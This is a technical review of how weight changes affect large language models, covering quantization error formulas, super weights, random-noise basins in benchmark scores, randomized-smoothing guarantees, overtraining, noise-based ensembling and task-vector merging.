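Malinovskii and colleagues measure α_l without computing a Hessian. They add random noise to only one layer and record the rise in perplexity. They do this at 15 noise levels and fit a straight line to the rise as a function of t_l². The slope of the line is α_l. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 matrices in its layers, so giving each one its own constant takes 3,360 measurements of perplexity. In a variant that needs no text, they feed the model random tokens and measure how much its output probabilities change.

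### What the formula predicts, and where it fails

With evenly spaced values, the error of a rounded weight is spread evenly over one gap of width g, and its average square is g²/12. Removing one bit halves the number of values and roughly doubles the gap, so the squared error grows about fourfold. (Going from 16 values to 8 leaves 7 gaps instead of 15, which makes the exact factor 4.6.)

Suppose, for illustration, that t² is 0.01 in every layer at 4 bits and that the constants α_l add up to 20. The predicted rise in perplexity is then 0.2 at 4 bits, 0.8 at 3 bits and 3.2 at 2 bits. The formula also helps in choosing how many bits to give each layer. If the model has two layers of equal size with constants 19 and 1, giving 5 bits to the more sensitive layer and 3 to the other takes the same storage as giving 4 to both, but reduces the predicted rise in perplexity from 0.20 to about 0.09.

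In the main test, Malinovskii and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to many different grids, from about 2 to 8 bits per weight, and compared the predicted and measured perplexity. The two were close above 3 bits and diverged below that. Their results for one family of grids give a rough independent check. Perplexity was 5.607 before rounding, 5.908 at 4.26 bits and 7.110 at 3.25 bits. Using about one bit fewer therefore made the increase in perplexity five times as large, 1.50 instead of 0.30. Fourfold growth would have given 1.20.

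The expansion should become inaccurate at low precision. Removing one bit doubles t, which multiplies the quadratic term by four and the neglected cubic term by eight, so the relative error of the prediction doubles. How many bits can be removed before the error is too large depends on the third derivatives, which nobody has measured for a large model.

Inside its range, the formula is useful in practice. Malinovskii and colleagues used it to choose the number of bits for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, without any calibration text:

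| Average bits per weight | Perplexity with GPTQ | Perplexity with bits chosen by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 7.133 | 6.388 |
| about 4 | 6.238 | 5.910 |
| 4.25 | 5.923 | 5.831 |

Part of the advantage comes from a better grid. In most formats a group of weights shares one spacing, which the largest weight determines. If all the weights lie between −1 and 1, a 4-bit grid has gaps of 0.13. Adding a weight of 10 widens the gaps to 0.73 and makes the squared error of the others about 30 times larger. A common remedy is to rotate the weights before rounding and undo the rotation in the signals, so the layer computes the same function. A suitable rotation turns a group with one weight of 8 and 127 zeros into 128 weights of size 0.71. Jokar proves that, for a group of given total strength on an evenly spaced grid, the error due to the shared spacing is smallest when all entries have the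 same size. After a random rotation the weights closely follow a bell curve, so Malinovskii and colleagues can also calculate t² from the grid alone.

Rotation has another benefit that bears on the theorem. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), which studies rounding the signals inside a model rather than its weights, reports that 3-bit rounding left 0.001 of a model's accuracy at induction, the continuing of patterns from earlier in the text. Random noise of the same size left 0.681. Randomly flipping the signs of the rounding errors, while keeping their sizes, made them no more harmful than random noise, so the harm came from how the errors lined up. Rounding in a randomly rotated frame, at an average of 3 bits, left 0.980. If the same holds for weights, constants measured with random noise should be a better guide to rounding after a rotation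 than before one.

### When a smaller layer error makes the model worse

The theorem covers how far the weights move. Malinovskii and colleagues state that it does not directly apply to the layer error that GPTQ minimizes, which also depends on the inputs. Jokar notes that the two measures agree, up to a constant per layer, only when the inputs to a layer are uncorrelated and equally strong in all directions. The toy example with the weights of 0.4 showed how much the two measures can differ when the inputs are strongly correlated.

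Engineers still minimize the layer error, which usually predicts performance fairly well. *Any-Rate* (2026), which describes a compression method for very low bit widths, reports that when settings differ substantially in layer error, those with lower error also have lower perplexity, although the layer error does not predict perplexity exactly.

Small reductions in a layer's rounding error do not reliably lower the model's perplexity. In *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from a 3-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made with AWQ, a method that rescales weights before rounding. They then changed the rounding of one layer at a time to lower its error on the calibration text. In 18 of 32 cases, the model's perplexity on that same text rose. In a larger experiment, they made 560 such changes, all of which lowered the layer error, and perplexity on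 held-out text rose in 413 cases. When they started from GPTQ's weights, it rose in 264 of 560, so lowering the layer error further was about as likely to raise perplexity as to lower it.

The rounded copy of a layer with the lower error on the calibration text can have the higher error on new text, because errors in the weights on an input add little to the measured error if that input is small in the calibration text. Suppose a layer has two inputs, with mean squares of 1 and 0.01 on the calibration text. Copy A of the layer has rounding errors of 0.1 and 1.0 in its two weights, and copy B has errors of 0.2 in both. Copy A's layer error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and copy B's is 0.0404. On new text where both inputs have a mean square of 1, copy A's error is 1.01 and copy B's is 0.08.

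Zhao and colleagues prove exactly when such a reversal can happen. They consider all changes to the inputs that add variance, up to a budget B. Let E₁ and E₂ be the rounding errors of two copies of a layer, the first with the lower calibration error. The first stays at least as good under every allowed change if and only if

B · (‖E₁u‖² − ‖E₂u‖²) ≤ error₂ − error₁

for every direction u, scaled so that a change along it uses up the budget. In the example, with the budget measured as added mean square, copy A loses its lead as soon as B exceeds 0.0204/0.96 = 0.021. The second input's mean square only has to rise from 0.01 to 0.031.

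*Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026) reports a similar case in a real model, LLaMA-3-8B at 4 bits. Three input channels in layer 14 were rarely active but extremely strong. When the calibration text did not activate them, the layer accounted for 61.3% of the error summed over all layers. Adding text that activated them cut the layer's error by 95%. According to the paper, the 61.3% should not be read as a share of lost accuracy, because accuracy falls as the error rises but not in proportion.

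Zhao and colleagues' theorem does not explain the 18 cases in which perplexity rose on the calibration text itself, where the inputs had not changed. Perplexity probably rose in these cases because the layer error counts all directions of the output equally, whereas later layers amplify some and are unaffected by others. Their remedy is a penalty for the worst input direction, which improved models rounded by six methods. The effects are modest. In one example, reducing the calibration error further raised perplexity on new text by 0.69%, while the penalized version lowered it by 0.32%.

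### Correcting errors from earlier layers

Rounding the weights in the first layer makes the inputs to the second slightly wrong. Several recent methods therefore adjust each layer to match the output it would have had in the original network, so that it compensates for error from earlier layers as well as its own. Guo asks when this is guaranteed to help.

Let d be the squared size of the inherited error that the layer is able to correct, and let c measure how far it overlaps with the layer's own new rounding error, in such a way that a positive c means the two partly cancel. Correcting with strength s, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction, changes the layer's squared error by

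−s(2 − s)d + 2sc

Full correction therefore helps only if c is at most half of d. Guo calculates the error exactly for two layers that each have a single weight of 1, with an input of 1. If the rounding errors are independent with variance 0.01, the average squared output error is 0.0201 without correction and 0.0101 with it.

The errors may not be independent, though. Suppose the first weight rounds from 1 to 1.25 and the second from 1 to 0.8. The errors cancel, and the output is still correct, at 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Correcting for the first error would change the second weight to 0.8 before it is rounded. If rounding then adds the same error of −0.2, the second weight becomes 0.6 and the output is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

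Guo proves that correction never raises the average squared output error on the calibration inputs for networks of any depth, provided that the network has no nonlinear steps and the rounding uses a fixed, unbounded grid with random offsets that make its errors independent of everything before. With ReLU, the guarantee can fail because noise switches units on or off. It can also fail when no units switch, because the correction can move error from inputs for which a unit is off, where it did no harm, to inputs for which the unit is on. The guarantee can also fail for grids with a limited number of values, including one with only four. These counterexamples refute a universal guarantee published in an earlier paper.

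Guo accepts that correction often works. In tests on two 8-billion-weight models rounded to 4 bits, correcting at half strength beat no correction for both models and for every text and random draw. But no rule for choosing the strength was consistently better than a simple layer-by-layer rule, and a strength that lowered the loss on the text used to choose it did not reliably lower it on new text.

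### Scaling laws for precision

The methods so far need the weights of a particular model. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a formula that needs only its size, its training data and the number of bits. They trained models of 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded them with GPTQ and fitted the loss that rounding added:

δ = C · (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) · e^(−P/γ_P)

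Here D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits after rounding, and C and the γs are fitted constants. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the measured values. Its dependence on bits has the same form as the fourfold rule, which corresponds to γ_P = 1/ln 4 ≈ 0.72.

Surprisingly, rounding does more damage to models trained on more data. The exponents of D and N were similar, so the damage grows roughly with the number of tokens per weight. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on more data packs more information into a model's weights, which makes each weight's exact value matter more. If so, more training can eventually make a rounded model worse. For example, doubling the data might lower the loss by 0.03 before rounding but increase the loss added by rounding from 0.06 to 0.10, so the rounded model's loss would rise by 0.01. Training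 on about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of computing power, but Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000, beyond the experiments' limit of roughly 1,000.

Kumar and colleagues also studied models that train with rounded weights from the start and can adapt to them. Fewer bits then act like fewer weights:

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ_w))

If γ_w were 2, an 8-billion-weight model with 4-bit weights would perform like a full-precision model with 6.9 billion weights. The fit used more than 465 training runs, and its predictions were checked on models of up to 1.7 billion weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses an effective number of weights, for models that train at very low precision.

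A separate study from the same month also found that rounding adds more loss after training on more data, but it did not isolate the effect of data. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) rounded snapshots from the training of the Pythia models, up to about 206 billion tokens, and found that the added loss grew as D^0.53. At that rate, ten times the data would multiply the added loss by 3.4. However, the learning rate falls during a training run, so later snapshots have had a lower learning rate as well as more tokens.

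*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) separates the effect of training length from that of learning rate decay. Its training runs branched off from a constant learning rate at different points between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and the rate decayed from there. The damage from rounding grew only slightly during the constant phase, jumped when the rate decayed, and ended up similar in all the runs, regardless of how many tokens they had seen. When the rate instead fell smoothly over the whole run, the damage did vary with the length of training, but the peak learning rate mattered more, and some settings improved both the loss and the tolerance of rounding.

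This fits with the rise in curvature that Kalra and colleagues saw in their smaller runs as the learning rate decayed. They measured it only along the direction of training, however, so the link to rounding is plausible but untested. Fits like those of Kumar and colleagues may still predict well for models that people train in the same way. As an account of why rounding does more harm to heavily trained models, the number of tokens per weight now looks incomplete. (Overtraining comes up again in the experiments with random noise.)

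### Super weights

Pruning can usually remove many weights with little harm. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models could lose 30–50% of their weights, smallest first, before performance collapsed. But *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a few weights are critical, and that deleting just one of them can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Llama-7B produced gibberish after losing one, and its accuracy on test questions fell to chance, according to Apple's summary of the work.

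Super weights sit in the last matrix of a feed-forward step, where they produce very large spikes in the signal. The spikes hardly depend on the input. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. They also zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed in five models, and performance collapsed in all five. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a multiple-choice score can miss most of the damage.

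Subramanian and colleagues had no such list for five newer models, so they deleted the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They conclude that some language models have no super weights. The experiment shows that size alone is a poor way to find super weights, but it does not quite support their conclusion, because they did not look for the spikes that identified the original ones.

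The linearity theorem would greatly underestimate the damage from removing a super weight. A feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 8B has 58.7 million weights. Suppose one of them is 100 times the typical size. Setting it to zero gives t² = 10,000/58.7 million, or 0.00017, compared with 0.01 in the earlier 4-bit example. The formula therefore predicts about a sixtieth of the damage that 4-bit rounding of the same matrix would do. This is because it spreads the curvature evenly over the layer, which gives the super weight only one part in 58.7 million.

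Measuring α_l more carefully would not help. Noise at t = 0.1 moves each weight by a tenth of the typical size, which is a tenth of a percent of the super weight, so the noise tests never come near the change that ruins the model. The layer error that GPTQ uses would be more likely to detect this damage, since it multiplies each weight's change by the strength of the signal that the weight receives. But it too adds up harm over a whole layer without accounting for how later layers use the output. In Datta and colleagues' experiment, deleting about 1,500 weights ruined a 3-billion-weight model, which suggests that such fragile points are not limited to one or two weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar result at a larger scale. It studies models that send each token through a few of many separate feed-forward blocks, or experts, and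 finds that the output depends heavily on a very small set of them.

An important weight is also not necessarily a good one to train. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65% to 26.3%, close to chance. Fine-tuning 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%. Most of the largest weights were probably not super weights in the original sense, since they were selected by size, but the difference between the two results is large either way.

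## Experiments that add random noise to the weights

Malinovskii and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time to measure each layer's sensitivity. Other researchers add noise to every weight at once to see how far the weights can move before the model stops working. Noise is a useful baseline because its direction is random. If another weight change of the same length does more harm, the extra harm must come from the direction of that change.

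### Basins in benchmark scores

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They drew a random number from a standard bell curve for every weight, multiplied all the numbers by a scale σ and added them to the weights. As they raised σ, they measured the models' scores on benchmarks for general knowledge (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), writing code (HumanEval) and refusing harmful requests (AdvBench).

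With a little noise, the scores hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 84% in mathematics and 76% in general knowledge up to σ = 0.0015, which is about a tenth of a typical starting weight in a layer of width 4,096. Its safety score stayed at 100% up to σ = 0.001. With more noise, the scores collapsed. The code benchmark shows the whole range:

| Noise scale σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
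|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code score, Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. They compared six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that larger models have wider basins. The 0.5-billion-weight model had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Wider layers usually have smaller weights, so the same σ is a larger relative change in the larger models, which makes their wider basins more striking. The width also varied between skills. In Llama and Qwen, the safety score tolerated as much noise as general knowledge did, but in Mistral it tolerated much less.

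Each of these plots follows a single random direction. To check whether most directions behave the same way, Chen and colleagues sampled many of them and applied the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. For example, if 100 randomly chosen directions all preserve a score, one can infer that at least 94.8% of all directions do, because if the true share were lower, the chance of all 100 preserving it would be below 0.5%. They conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at σ = 0.01. The test does not rule out a minority of harmful directions, and it covers only one model and one benchmark.

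The noise scales in the paper are also hard to reconcile. In the raw scores, safety holds steady only up to 0.001 and code is at zero by 0.006, yet in the test safety is intact at 0.01. The general pattern of a flat region followed by a collapse does not depend on the exact scale, but the exact widths of the flat regions are unreliable.

The edge of the basin appears only when a benchmark scores answers as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on the probabilities the model assigns, performance declined smoothly, with no edge. This may be because small shifts in the probabilities do not exceed the margin, so the model's answers stay the same.

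Chen and colleagues argue that margins are only part of the explanation. They asked noised copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack into a government database, always taking the top token so that the noise was the only source of variation. The copies all refused but worded their replies differently, so the noise had changed some of the top tokens without changing the decision. This shows that copies in the same basin can produce different text. However, a safety benchmark gives every refusal the same mark, so the score can stay the same even when the output changes a lot.

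### The most damaging direction

Chen and colleagues also searched for the most harmful direction by repeatedly adjusting a weight change to raise the loss, while keeping it the same length as the random noise. When they moved the models along the directions they had found, all three lost every skill at the smallest step plotted, so the plots do not show how small a step is enough to do this. The contrast with noise fits the quadratic formula, in which the rise in loss depends on the average curvature for noise and on the largest eigenvalue for the worst direction.

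Fine-tuning directions fell between the two. Qwen2.5-7B had a narrower basin along the direction of ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions, than it had with random noise. The model quickly lost its safety but kept its other skills when its weights moved along the direction of ten training steps on harmful requests.

### A guarantee from noise tolerance

A model that tolerates noise also comes with a guarantee against every weight change of limited length, including a malicious one. Chen and colleagues derive it by randomized smoothing, a method that other researchers had developed for changes to a network's input. Let S(θ) be a benchmark score between 0 and 1, and let G(θ) be its average over noised copies of the model:

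G(θ) = average of S(θ + ε), where ε is noise of scale σ

Suppose this average is p at the original weights. After any weight change Δθ,

G(θ + Δθ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

To derive the bound, picture the noised copies as two clouds of points, one around the old weights and one around the new. The clouds have the same shape, so they differ only along the line between their centres. Let t be the position along this line, measured from the old centre in units of σ, and let r be the length of Δθ. The density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

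e^(rt/σ − r²/2σ²)

which increases with t.

The bound must hold for every score function whose average over the old cloud is p. The worst such function puts its high scores where the new cloud is thinnest compared with the old one, so it is 1 wherever t is below some cutoff c and 0 everywhere else. A share Φ(c) of the old cloud lies below the cutoff, so c = Φ⁻¹(p). The centre of the new cloud is r/σ further along the line, so only a share Φ(c − r/σ) of it lies below the cutoff. This share is the right-hand side of the bound.

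The guarantee covers only very short distances. The following calculation applies the formula directly and is not from the paper. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the values Chen and colleagues use for the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, the guarantee falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.003 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.003 × 1.28 = 0.0038. But noise of the same scale over 7.6 billion weights has a typical length of 0.003 × √(7.6 billion), or about 260. That is some 68,000 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5, yet the noised copies still average at least 90%.

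The gap comes from the number of dimensions. The noise vector is long because it combines small movements in 7.6 billion directions, but it typically moves the weights by only 0.003 along any one direction. Suppose the score drops from 1 to 0 once the weights move more than 0.0038 in one particular direction. Only one noised copy in ten moves that far, so the average score is still 0.9. Shifting the original weights by 0.0038 in that direction before adding the noise makes half of the new copies fail. A noise test cannot rule out such a drop, so the guarantee has to allow for it.

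Real fine-tuning goes much further than 0.0038. The shortest distance that Chen and colleagues list is 0.071, for training on harmful requests at a low learning rate, and the formula then guarantees practically nothing. Training on Alpaca moved the weights by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate. They acknowledge that common fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, which they put at a distance of 0.01. (By the formula, the guarantee there is only about 2%.)

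The bound applies to the average performance of the noised copies, not to the fine-tuned model itself. If the fine-tuned weights were in a tiny region where the model fails, nearly all the noised copies would land outside that region and the average would stay high. To benefit from the guarantee, a developer would have to add fresh noise to the weights before running the model. Chen and colleagues propose doing this, and report that a single noised copy performs about as well as the average of many.

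### Training a model to tolerate noise

Chen and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, adding noise to the weights at every step to widen the model's basin. Its loss on web text was 2.97, slightly worse than the 2.94 of a model trained ordinarily. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its loss on the same web text to 3.37, compared with 3.49 for the ordinary model. Noise tolerance therefore seems to reduce forgetting, at least in a small model.

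They also expect benign fine-tuning to do less harm than blind noise, so they treat the harm from noise as an upper limit on the harm from such fine-tuning. Their measurements do not support this. They tested another GPT-2 model, trained with a form of dropout that multiplies the signals by random numbers. Noise with σ = 0.035 raised this model's loss on web text to 4.97, and the ordinary model's to 7.41. But after fine-tuning on C4, a different collection of web text, the dropout model's loss was 10.42 and the ordinary model's was 8.53. The model that tolerated noise better was therefore more fragile under fine-tuning.

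Going by the paper's units, the fine-tuning moved the weights a hundredth as far as the noise did, but it still harmed both models more. This is what we would expect from the earlier argument that, in wide layers, aligned changes add up and random ones mostly cancel.

### Does longer training make a model fragile?

Chen and colleagues report that the basin of their GPT-2 model gradually widened during training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that longer training makes models more sensitive to noise. They trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added noise in proportion to the size of the starting weights and measured perplexity on the same kind of text.

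The same amount of noise raised perplexity by steadily more as the number of training tokens increased. Springer and colleagues call this "progressive sensitivity". Longer training also improved the model before noise was added, so perplexity after noise first fell and then rose. With more noise, the turning point came earlier. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Springer and colleagues call the stage at which more pretraining makes the modified model worse "catastrophic overtraining".

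They found a similar reversal in OLMo-1B, an open model with public snapshots from its training. Before fine-tuning, the snapshot trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on a set of instructions, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions, roughly the level of a snapshot trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They did not see this in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But those models were trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller one, so the result does not show that larger size prevents the reversal.

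Springer and colleagues also prove that the effect occurs in a simple network that multiplies two matrices of width d. The network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by s². It also makes noise more harmful, because each matrix now contains the pattern with strength √s and amplifies the noise in the other matrix. If the noise has scale γ, this adds dγ²s to the average loss for each of the two matrices. Learning the pattern therefore changes the loss after noise by

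2dγ²s − s² = (2dγ² − s)s

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 2. Learning a pattern of strength 5 lowers the loss after noise by 15, but learning a pattern of strength 1 raises it by 1. The network learns the weak patterns last, so beyond a certain point more training raises the loss after noise.

The conflict with the widening basin may arise partly because the teams measured different things. The basins in large models are flat regions of benchmark scores, whereas Springer and colleagues measured perplexity. Both findings could be right if longer training increases the effect of noise on the logits but increases the margins even more. Rescaling in the plots may also contribute to the conflict. Chen and colleagues rescale their benchmark curves to run from 0 to 1. If they did the same for the GPT-2 curves, a given rise in loss would look smaller as the model improved, and the basin could seem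 to widen even if the noise did no less harm.

The models also differed in length of training. Chen and colleagues describe a training budget of eight times the usual 20 tokens per weight, or about 160. The 30-million-weight models in the other study received between about 130 and 4,300 tokens per weight, so the two ranges hardly overlap. A model might become more tolerant of noise early in training and less tolerant later.

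A third difference is the learning rate. The GPT-2 basins come from successive points in one training run, so the learning rate may have differed between them. Springer and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of tokens and lowered the learning rate smoothly to zero in every run, but the longer runs spent more steps at high rates. In the quantization experiments of the previous section, the learning-rate schedule largely determined whether longer training increased the damage from rounding.

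To settle the question, researchers could train models of several sizes at a constant learning rate, branch off runs after different numbers of tokens, and lower the rate in the same way in each branch. They would then add the same noise to every model and measure perplexity and benchmark scores. If the rise in perplexity were the same in all the branches, the learning-rate schedule would explain most of what Springer and colleagues found. If perplexity became more sensitive while the basins in the scores widened, both findings would hold, each for its own measure. If both measures became more sensitive, the widening would probably be limited to small models or the early part of training.

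### Improving a model by random guessing

Noise can also make a model better at a particular task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) describe a method they call RandOpt. It adds different random noise to each of up to 5,000 copies of a model, scores each copy on a small set of examples from the task and keeps the best, usually 50. For a new question, each of these copies gives an answer, and RandOpt returns the most common one.

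RandOpt was tested on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. One task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target number. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose by 20.2 points on Countdown, by 13.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and by only 0.5 on a story-writing task. RandOpt mostly matched or beat two standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of computation in training, but those methods gave one answer per question, while RandOpt took a vote among 50 answers. With voting, the accuracy of the models trained by reinforcement learning also rose, to about 79% on Countdown.

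Gan and Isola attribute the gains to what they call a thicket, a dense set of specialised models around the pretrained weights. They added noise with σ = 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights and measured the share of noised copies that beat the original by a given margin. This share rose with model size for every margin they tried. Copies that did best on one task often did badly on others, and this specialisation also increased with model size.

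The effect also appeared in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. With no pretraining, noise hardly changed the shape of the network's predictions. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other curves, copies with added noise continued the same curve in many different ways, and some copies fitted a straight test line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, and noise could not improve it. Varied training data therefore seems to matter for the effect.

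Much of the improvement in language models is superficial. On grade-school math with Qwen2.5-3B, 19.0 points of the gain came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from wrong answers that the vote corrected. Gan and Isola report this breakdown themselves and note that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning also comes from formatting.

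These gains are compatible with basins in which scores do not change, because a model's scores can stay flat on tasks it already does as well as it can and still rise on others. Gan and Isola make a similar point about pretraining, which minimizes an average loss over many tasks. That average can be flat even where the losses on individual tasks are not. The noise scales of the two papers are again difficult to compare, since σ = 0.005 roughly halved the code score of Qwen2.5-7B in the earlier table.

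### Similar gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but argued that a thicket isn't needed to explain them. Adding noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, followed by selection and voting, raised its accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. They then added noise to one layer at a time. Noise in any single layer improved accuracy substantially, and noise in the later layers recovered the most. Even noise in a single matrix of the first layer recovered at least 85% of the full gain.

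The next experiment left the weights alone and changed only the logits. Each "copy" is the same model with its own list of random numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, which it adds to the logits at every step of every question. In the earlier four-word example, where "all" leads "the" by 0.3, a copy that subtracts 0.2 from "all" and adds 0.2 to "the" will choose "the". It will favor "the" over "all" whenever their logits are close. Selection and voting work as before.

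Dufour and colleagues also tested ordinary sampling, in which the unchanged model answers each question 50 times, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the most common answer wins. There is no selection step. The table gives accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct:

| Task | Original model | Noise in all weights | Random logit biases | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
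| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

The weight noise had the advantage of 5,000 copies to select from, compared with 1,000 for the logit biases. When both methods had 5,000, their results did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 pairs of model and task. The logit biases were significantly better on three pairs and significantly worse on three others, none of which involved a reasoning task.

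Voting over varied answers therefore accounts for most of the gain in strong models. In weaker models, selection also helps. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, sampling and voting reached at most 34.3%, while weight noise with selection reached 37.4%. Selection can work because a copy keeps the same weight change or logit bias for every question, so its score on the selection examples helps predict how well it will answer later ones. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers for every token, so there is no lasting copy to select.

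Dufour and colleagues also checked whether small weight noise acts mainly by shifting the logits, as the linear formula for wide networks suggests. At σ = 0.001, the scale they used in their experiments, the formula reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the top token. At 0.004 it reproduced 47.2%, and at 0.006 only 25.3%. These results support their account of the gains at small σ, but give it much less support at σ = 0.005, where Gan and Isola measured how common the specialists are.

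Averaging the weights of the selected copies, instead of taking a vote, raised accuracy on Countdown only from 66.6% to 68.4%. If the noise had moved all the copies towards the same better model, averaging should have worked well. The small gain fits better with the idea that the copies are different specialists, because averaging 50 unrelated weight changes cancels most of each one.

The reply shows that the gains do not require special structure near the pretrained weights, but Dufour and colleagues accept that such structure may exist. A more methodical search of the nearby weights might find something that random noise does not. Their language experiments also stop at 7 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently. Similar accuracies also do not prove that the noised copies and the biased logits succeed for the same reason. A vote among many specialist copies could produce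 the same score as a vote among varied guesses from one model.

### Why a random change can help

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation in which the weights still matter. They found that most of what fine-tuning adds to a model's internal signals is the same for every input. They therefore trained a single vector for each layer and added it to the model's signals for every input. This raised average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, which can respond differently to each input. A constant vector cannot work out the answer to a question, so the model must already have most of the ability it needs, which the vector brings out.

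On this account, a random weight change helps when it pushes the signals into a region where such an ability becomes active. Gröger and colleagues estimated the size of these regions for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning the last word of the input. They stretched, shrank and rotated each trained vector and recorded how much of its effect remained. They then made 300 noised copies of each model, kept the best 20 for each behaviour and tested them on new examples.

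Copies that still beat the original on new examples were more common for behaviours with larger regions (rank correlation 0.43). The search found no such copies in the quarter of cases with the smallest regions, and found some in 17% of cases in the quarter with the largest. On grade-school mathematics, it found them for 12 of the 18 models. On average, though, only 20% of the selected copies kept their advantage on new questions, so much of the advantage they showed during selection was luck.

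The correlation is moderate and covers only the eight models in which the search succeeded for at least one behaviour. It does not show that the successful copies work by a constant push. Gröger and colleagues could test this by splitting a noised copy's effect on the signals into a constant part and a part that varies with the input, as they did for LoRA, and checking whether the constant part alone preserves the gain. The test would also show how far their account agrees with the logit experiments, because a fixed logit bias is a constant push applied at the last step.

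## Experiments with fine-tuning, merging and editing

Researchers have tried to predict the effects of fine-tuning, merging and editing from the weight change, the networks' gradients and internal signals, and how much the outputs change.

### Adding and averaging task vectors

A task vector is a network's fine-tuned weights minus its original weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ₀

Engineers add a task vector to the original weights to give the network a skill, or subtract it to weaken a behaviour. To combine tasks A and B, they use

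θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

where λ is a scale they choose. With λ = ½, the result is the plain average of the two fine-tuned networks.

The linear formula for wide networks would justify both adding and subtracting task vectors, because their effects on the outputs would add up. The tasks can still interfere, because τ_B may also change the outputs on task A's inputs.

Two weights are enough to show this. Suppose both start at zero and every task has a target output of 1. If a task's output is w₁ + w₂, gradient descent moves the weights to (½, ½). If it is w₁ − w₂, they move to (½, −½), and if it is w₁ alone, they move to (1, 0). Merging two of these task vectors gives the following outputs:

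| Outputs of the two tasks | After adding the vectors | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| w₁ + w₂ and w₁ | 2 and 1.5 | 1 and 0.75 |

Even in a perfectly linear model, which pairs of vectors merge well depends on the merging method. Adding works perfectly for the first pair because the vectors are perpendicular, but averaging them loses half of each skill. The vectors in the second pair partly share a direction, so adding them overshoots and averaging works fairly well.

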